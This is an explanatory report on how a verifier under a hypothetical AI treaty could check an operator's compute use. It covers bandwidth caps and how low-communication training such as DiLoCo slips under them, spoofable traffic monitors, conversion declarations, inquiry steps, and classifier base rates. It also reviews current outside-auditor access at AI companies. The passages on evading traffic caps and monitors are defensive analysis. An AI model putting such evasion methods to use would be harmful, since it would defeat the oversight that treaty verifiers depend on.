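In the last test, the two servers used a method called DiLoCo, training separately for 500 steps before combining their changes. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts still set off the alert.

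A hard cap would have been less decisive. At 1 MB/s, sending 100 GB takes 28 hours. Judging from its traffic, the ordinary run seems to have lasted about an hour and a half, so the cap would have slowed the low-communication version roughly 20-fold. MIRI gives 100-fold as an example of a prohibitive slowdown.

The test setup was also easy to cheat, and MIRI calls this version "trivially spoofable". The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, took a reading only every 15 seconds and didn't cover every network connection. In the ranking above, this setup counts as a software change, however slow the links are during an inspection. It would count as a hardware change only if a device that the operator can't reconfigure limited the link speed and no cables bypassed that device.

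### Lucid Computing's 350-fold estimate

Lucid Computing designed a hardware version called traffic shaping. Each group, or pod, would be a single rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, and a device on its outside link would cap traffic at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router would also send each incoming request to a random pod. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest on these pods would take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long.

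The estimate starts from a guess that today's largest models have about 6 trillion parameters, which makes the forbidden model 60 trillion. The steps are as follows:

1. The model's weights and the values used to update them take up 480 TB during training. A pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory, so the operator must spread the model over at least 16 pods.
2. Each token's data has to cross the 15 boundaries between those pods twice, once forward and once back. At about 8 kB per crossing after compression, that is 240 kB per token.
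3. Without a cap, each pod could train on 12,000 tokens per second. That would require 2.9 GB/s, about 23 times what the link allows.
4. Because the router picks pods at random, only one delivery in 16 reaches a pod holding the right part of the model. Multiplying 23 by 16 gives about 370, which the company rounds down.

This is Lucid Computing's own figure for a system it hasn't built yet, and an AI research tool produced the appendix that contains the calculation. Many of the assumptions favor the cheater, such as perfect overlap between computing and communicating, and the company's central estimates are slowdowns of 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. But the result depends heavily on the router. If the operator could choose which pods sat behind which router, it could avoid the random misses, and the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold. The company therefore wants auditors to shuffle the pods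 among routers regularly.

The estimate also doesn't apply to smaller models. Under the same assumptions, a model with 200 billion parameters needs about 1.6 TB of memory during training, which fits easily in one pod, and even in a group of 72 H100s. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are then unnecessary. Each group could hold a full copy of the model and combine its changes with the others only occasionally, as in the DiLoCo test.

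The table applies this to the 10,000 chips at the invented site. It assumes groups of 72, a ten-second training step, one exchange every 500 steps at one byte per parameter, and no computing during the exchange.

| Cap on each group | Time for one exchange | Time to do the missing 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seconds | 6 days |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 27 minutes | 8 days |
| 1 MB/s (MIRI's hard cap) | 2.3 days | About 8 months |

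So a cap that might stop a 60-trillion-parameter model would barely delay the run the invented treaty forbids. Lucid Computing expects the router to hinder such runs too, and nobody has publicly shown that DiLoCo works at this size. The largest public runs the company found had about 10 billion parameters. But a verifier shouldn't rely on DiLoCo failing at this size, because it has already worked on smaller models.

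### When inference needs more bandwidth

Honest inference may not fit under the tighter cap. MIRI's estimate of 1.4 MB/s for a 72-GPU group is above its own 1 MB/s limit, and the image test came close to that limit with only two GPUs per server. Lucid Computing calculates that a busy rack needs 5–6 MB/s to take in text, and 30–60 MB/s if customers send many images. The invented site has slower chips and lower demand. Its groups of 72 would handle only about 0.1 MB/s of text, so it could accept the tighter cap as long as it didn't offer images.

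Software agents add to the traffic because, under traffic shaping, web searches and code must run outside the pods. Each result comes back as a new request, which may go to a different pod and so has to carry the whole conversation again. The company allowed for this in its cap, but if operators later needed ten times the bandwidth, its 350-fold estimate would fall to 35-fold.

Loading a model is a more immediate problem. Copying 6 TB of weights into a pod takes 13 hours at 125 MB/s and 69 days at 1 MB/s. MIRI suggests checking the weights on a trusted server and then exempting them from the limit.

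Bigger models also need bigger groups, because more chips have to work on each answer. The limit on link speed doesn't affect training inside a group. In 90 days at 40% utilization, 72 H100s can do 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP without sending data outside the group. A group of 400 can do 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over half of the additional compute that would bring the declared run to the compute limit. A treaty therefore has to set the size of the groups as well as the speed of the links between them.

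Even a well-chosen limit would let rollouts through, so the operator of a converted cluster would still have to pass the token balance check and show where its outputs went. At the invented site, small groups with a hard cap of around 1 MB/s would still be worth having, because a six-day job would take months, giving inspectors many chances to notice it.

### What Russia disputed under New START

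New START, the treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers for long-range nuclear weapons, deployed or not. A side could take one off the count by destroying it or by converting it so that it could no longer launch long-range missiles or carry nuclear arms. When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared exactly 800. Russia objected that this left out 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers that the United States had converted, and four missile silos that it had reclassified as training silos. Including them would have brought the total to 901.

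The silo dispute was about a label, but the other conversions physically changed the hardware. According to public descriptions, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missile and bolting the covers shut. The Air Force converted the bombers by removing the switch that let the crew enable nuclear weapons, along with some of the wiring, and putting a plate where the switch had been.

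Russian inspectors could examine the converted equipment and see that the parts were gone, but they couldn't see how hard it would be to put them back. Each submarine still had 20 working tubes, and other B-52Hs still carried nuclear weapons, so the United States had to keep the parts, tools and trained crews. Russia said it couldn't confirm that the weapons could no longer perform their old role, and it wanted irreversible changes. The United States maintained that its procedures met the treaty's requirements. Russia was still complaining about the conversions when it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

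Both governments could have been sincere, because one was describing the current weapons and the other was worried about what they could become. The same argument could easily arise at the invented site. If the operator removes the fast cables from 10,000 chips, a technician could replace them with identical cables from the other 10,000 chips across the hall. A treaty should set a minimum number of days that undoing the change must take, and avoid the word "irreversible", since almost any change to a data center can be undone with enough money.

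### What a conversion declaration should contain

| Entry | Example for the 10,000 inference chips |
|---|---|
| Date | Day 60 of the 90-day period, when inspectors saw the finished work |
| Hardware changes | No fast links between groups of 72 chips, a sealed 1 MB/s limiter on each group, and the serial number and location of every part taken out |
| Demonstration | A test training job across several groups that stays below an agreed speed, while ordinary inference still works |
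| Repeat inspection | Unannounced visits no more than 20 days apart, with a tamper-evident traffic meter on each group |
| Reversal time | Two weeks, based on a timed trial |

The date matters because a conversion can't explain how the chips were used before it. In the first 60 days, these chips could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, twice the treaty's limit. The operator still has to account for those chip-hours in the ordinary way.

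For the demonstration, inspectors should choose the groups and bring their own training programs, including a low-communication one. A program supplied by the operator might run slowly for reasons unrelated to the cables.

Inspectors should also measure the reversal time in a trial. The operator's technicians would restore one group under supervision, using the parts they have on site, and then convert it again. Inspectors would scale up the result assuming that many crews work at once, because an operator in a hurry wouldn't refit 139 groups one after another. If spare cables and switches are in the building, their delivery time counts as zero. Moving them to a warehouse that both sides have sealed would lengthen the reversal time at less cost than destroying them.

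The 20-day inspection interval is the two weeks needed to reverse the conversion plus the six days needed for the missing training. It should get shorter if the operator buys faster chips or stocks more parts. An operator that refuses the trial can still declare the conversion, but the verifier should then assume the operator could reverse it within hours and keep checking those chips like any others.

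## Accept, reject or leave the explanation open

A single test rarely settles whether an operator's explanation is true. For example, token counts may support the claim that the compute was used for inference, but part of that claim may remain unchecked because a log is missing. Both sides should therefore agree, before any dispute, on the steps the verifier will follow and the conclusions it may reach.

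### The order of inquiry

These steps run roughly from the least intrusive to the most. The deadlines are suggestions for the invented treaty.

| Step | Finished by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | Day 0 | The verifier states the gap, the chips and the dates, and tells the operator to delete nothing |
| Records | Day 14 | The operator hands over its logs, bills and job records, or commits to them by hash |
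| Cross-checks | Day 21 | The verifier compares the records with chip counts, power readings and outside accounts |
| Sampled re-runs | Day 35 | The verifier picks jobs at random and repeats them |
| Staff interviews | Day 45 | Inspectors ask employees about anything that doesn't match |
| On-site visit | Day 50 | Inspectors examine the machines and files still in doubt |

The deadline for records is short because the whole hypothetical site could complete a run at the threshold in about 15 days. The operator must commit to all its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. If evidence could disappear, as when an operator says certain racks are unplugged, inspectors should visit first and without notice.

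Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for ambiguous findings. It starts with requests for clarification, which arms control treaties have often handled through a permanent commission of experts. The next step is a focused investigation of the facility or staff in question, for instance by sampling more of their work. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly takes a new physical inventory when a nuclear plant's accounts are unclear, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues note that such delay and expense give operators a reason to avoid ambiguity.

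If doubts remain, the verifier can ask for tests that reveal more than a yes or no, and eventually ask to have inspectors read the operator's code. In extreme cases it can demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips. At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing the whole invented site would waste $960,000 of chip time a day. Pausing only the 3,000 chips in the research row would waste $144,000 a day, so the verifier should limit a pause to the chips in question where it can.

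### Four possible findings

| Finding | What justifies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Two independent kinds of evidence support the claim, and any unexplained remainder is too small to put a run over the limit | The verifier closes the question |
| Accepted with conditions | The evidence supports the claim so far, but the operator could still change the outcome, for example by training on stored answers | Escrow, meters or a register of stored outputs |
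| Rejected | Reliable evidence contradicts the claim, or the operator refuses a check that the treaty requires | The chip-hours return to the compute balance as unexplained |
| Unresolved | The evidence is too weak either way, and the amount could change the verdict | Further checks by a fixed date, with limits on the chips or models involved |

Rejecting an explanation does not establish a violation. Chips the operator called idle might have been serving customers, which the invented treaty allows.

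An unresolved finding needs a deadline, or an operator could benefit from keeping its records unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability, so that nobody can combine several ambiguous violations into a large one. Under the invented treaty, the verifier could deduct half of the unresolved compute from the limit on the operator's next run. An honest operator with poor records would lose some of its allowance but could keep its site running.

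### Who has to prove what

The operator should have to produce the evidence, because it holds nearly all the records and a verifier that had to find them alone would usually fail. The verifier should have to prove a violation, because no operator can prove that it never copied a set of weights. A treaty that demanded such proof would put every honest operator in breach.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a refusal to cooperate. The verifier could presume that the refusal hides a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or a treaty could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural rule is safer because the verifier can penalize the refusal without claiming to know what the chips did.

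Missing logs are an intermediate case between refusal and honest failure, so their weight should depend on how much computation they could hide. If the invented site lost one day of logs for every chip, the gap would cover 480,000 chip-hours. Even at 50% utilization, that is about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the 10²⁴ FLOP allowed earlier for errors. At 40% utilization, a gap of just under three days could hide the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would bring the declared run to the limit.

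The verifier should also ask whether the operator reported the failure when it happened and whether other records survive. Suppose the scheduler's disk failed, the operator reported it that afternoon, and the server meters show the same power pattern as on the days before and after. The verifier can reasonably fill the gap from those days. If the logs vanished after the written question arrived, the verifier should count the missing hours as training until the operator shows otherwise.

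### How long to keep records

Prompts and answers can contain medical or classified information, so Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep them for only a few days if no discrepancy appears. A few days is too short for the invented treaty, because its verifier asks questions after a 90-day period has ended.

Storing the 29 trillion tokens in the earlier inference estimate would be cheap. They would take up about 116 TB as text. At the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for 2 TB, the drives would cost about $5,200, compared with $43 million for the chip-hours.

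To protect privacy, the operator could keep only a random sample of conversations. It would send the verifier a hash of each one, and the verifier would choose which to keep without seeing any of them. The verifier should choose only after the operator has produced the answers, since an operator that knew the selection earlier could treat those requests differently.

Customers that forbid storage of their data could keep their own copies and submit them when asked. Baker and colleagues would let small customers vouch for their data, with identity checks on a few of them. However, a small customer might not notice if a smaller model answered its questions, and the operator would then have used less compute than it claimed.

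| Record | Suggested minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled prompts and answers | 30 days after the finding for that period | Re-runs and appeals |
| Scheduler logs, meter readings, bills and hashes | Five years | Small unexplained amounts add up, and witnesses may come forward late |
| Each model's starting weights, training data sources and compute total | As long as anyone uses the model or one trained from it | Earlier training counts toward later models |
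| Anything in an open dispute | Until the verifier closes it | Its loss could decide the case |

### What staff can add

An employee who knows of no violation may still know something that contradicts a declaration. For example, a technician could say which racks were being repaired in a certain week, and inspectors could compare the answer with the log. If a training run was hidden in the inference row, Baker and colleagues' list of likely witnesses would include the researchers who worked on it, the managers who ordered it, the staff who run the cluster and anyone who falsified the measurements.

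An operator could monitor its employees' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues recommend talking to them in person at an office the verifier controls. The operator would regularly send relevant staff there for visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Employees could privately check what the operator had declared about their own work. Both sides would agree in advance on which topics are allowed, to protect trade secrets.

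Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. But an operator that only wanted to add compute to its declared run might need far fewer people. If each accomplice independently had a 2% chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 87% with 100 accomplices and 18% with ten.

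Testimony can be wrong too. Rewards for whistleblowers could encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the claim. If a single employee disputes an explanation, the verifier should likewise use that account to decide where to look, and reject the explanation only if records or measurements support the account.

### What a flag from the classifier means

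Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if hidden training is rare. The chance that a flagged job is hidden training is

P = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of jobs that are hidden training, r is the share of training that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other work that it wrongly flags. For Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, r is 98.90% and f is 3.06%. They measured these rates on short windows of readings, so applying them to whole jobs is a simplification. The table assumes that 1% of 10,000 monitored jobs are hidden training.

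| Jobs | Hidden training | Other work | Share that is hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged once | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Flagged again by an independent check of equal quality | 98 | 9 | 91% |
| Flagged again, if half of the false alarms recur | 98 | 151 | 39% |

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of jobs are hidden training. If only 0.1% are, a job with one flag has a 3% chance of being hidden training, and a job with two independent flags has a 51% chance. If 10% are, a job with one flag has a 78% chance.

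Two checks are independent only if their errors have different causes. Kimpson and colleagues set three power-based rules to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary inference as training, then tried them on five workloads that weren't training but had a similar rhythm. All five scored as training. One was inference whose requests arrived in regular waves, and all three rules flagged it every time, so a second power-based check would have confirmed the first one's error.

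Using the verifier's own instrument, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, solves only part of this problem. The probe worked almost as well when they cut the number of readings 256-fold, so a cheaper one might be enough. But it relies on some of the same signs of training, so both methods could still flag an unusual but legitimate job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp published. At its default setting, the classifier caught all three runs that contained hidden training but also flagged every reading taken while a declared model was processing prompts. The test used different workloads from theirs, so it doesn't show that their method is worse overall.

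The same paper's alternative is a form of the pattern matching described earlier. It needs no examples of training, but it fails if its recordings don't cover everything the operator declared. Re-running the job is a better second check because it tests what the job did instead of what it resembled.

A reading that raises no flag is weaker evidence against hidden training when the training is well disguised. At the published detection rate, such a reading lowers the chance of hidden training from 1% to about 0.01%. For the hardest disguises to detect, which the classifier caught 43% of the time, it lowers the chance only to 0.6%.

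### False accusations and missed violations

A false accusation can drive away an operator's customers and expose its secrets. A rival government might raise doubts on purpose to see more of the site, and repeated false alarms could lead countries to leave the treaty. If the verifier misses a violation, the operator keeps a model it wasn't allowed to train, while other countries may have held back because they trusted the treaty.

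If p is the probability of a violation, a penalty makes sense when

p × harm from a missed violation > (1 − p) × harm from a false accusation

If the probability of a violation is 25%, the penalty is justified only if a missed violation would be more than three times as harmful as a false accusation. At 91%, the penalty is justified even if a false accusation would be ten times as harmful as a missed violation.

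An inspection does much less damage than a penalty, so a lower probability of a violation can justify it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has an adjustable threshold, and they expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company would. The verifier should use a sensitive setting to choose what to inspect, but require much stronger evidence before it accuses anyone publicly. Temporary limits should require an intermediate amount of evidence, since the verifier can lift them if it turns out to be wrong.

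### Findings on the invented site

Suppose the operator cooperates and the six steps produce the following evidence.

| Claim | Assumed evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 50% | Token counts match bills and internal records to within 1%; 300 re-runs match; no sampled answers appear in training data, but the operator has stored some | Accepted with conditions |
| Research, 15% | Plans, results and weights account for 5.0 million chip-hours; jobs using the other 1.5 million have no record of their starting weights | Unresolved |
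| Abandoned run, 10% | The loss jumps again in a re-run; checkpoints match their hashes; the declared model used neither its weights nor its data | Accepted with conditions |
| Idle chips, 7% | Server meters show 750 of the 1,400 chips idle throughout, but 650 near full power for 40 days | Rejected for the 650 chips |
| Scientific computing, 5% | University chemists supply their code and results, and re-runs match | Accepted |

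As proposed earlier, the conditions are a register of stored answers for the inference claim and escrow for the abandoned run's checkpoints. The verifier can then leave the abandoned run's 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP out of the declared model's total.

The 650 chips ran for 624,000 chip-hours while the operator said they were idle. At 50% utilization, they could have done 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another 4 × 10²³ FLOP could fall within the 1% margin on inference. Even if all of that went into the declared model, its total would be about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit. The operator falsely said the chips were idle, but that doesn't prove illegal training.

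The unresolved research jobs could have done another 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The verifier therefore can't confirm compliance or prove a violation. It should give the operator 30 days to explain the 650 chips and find the missing weights. Meanwhile, it should interview the people who ran the research jobs and check whether the declared model's weights moved unusually far between any two checkpoints. The operator should pause training of that model until the verifier finishes, but it can keep serving customers.

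If nothing new emerges in the 30 days, the verifier could deduct all of the compute in the rejected idle claim and half of that in the unresolved research claim from the limit on the operator's next run. That would cut the limit to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator should also remain barred from training the declared model further, because that model may already be over the limit.

### What auditors can see today

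No AI company currently gives outside auditors all the access assumed in this example. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for an external auditor or evaluator at each company but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The auditor's job is to assess whether the company's own safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Such an audit could find that the controls work without checking how the company used its chips.

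On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

OpenAI had already named four outside assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data, unfinished models and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

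But the access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Apollo, one of the four assessors, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A safety researcher quoted there said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

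Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI also recently fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for the outside researchers investigating the attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information with outsiders, and warns that the firings may discourage others from talking to assessors.

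Companies and evaluators have also argued over who controls the reports. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, saying that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

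The Hugging Face inquiry shows how access can affect the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings but said that, when writing and redacting the report, they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators again.

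A treaty inspectorate could avoid some of these disputes by reporting confidentially to governments. The operator could ask it to withhold secret details from the public, but shouldn't be able to change its conclusions. The inspectorate would also need the right to choose whom to interview and to use what they say. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Under the same terms, if a technician said the "idle" chips had been used for training, a verifier could use that to guide its investigation but couldn't publish it without the operator's confirmation or independent proof.
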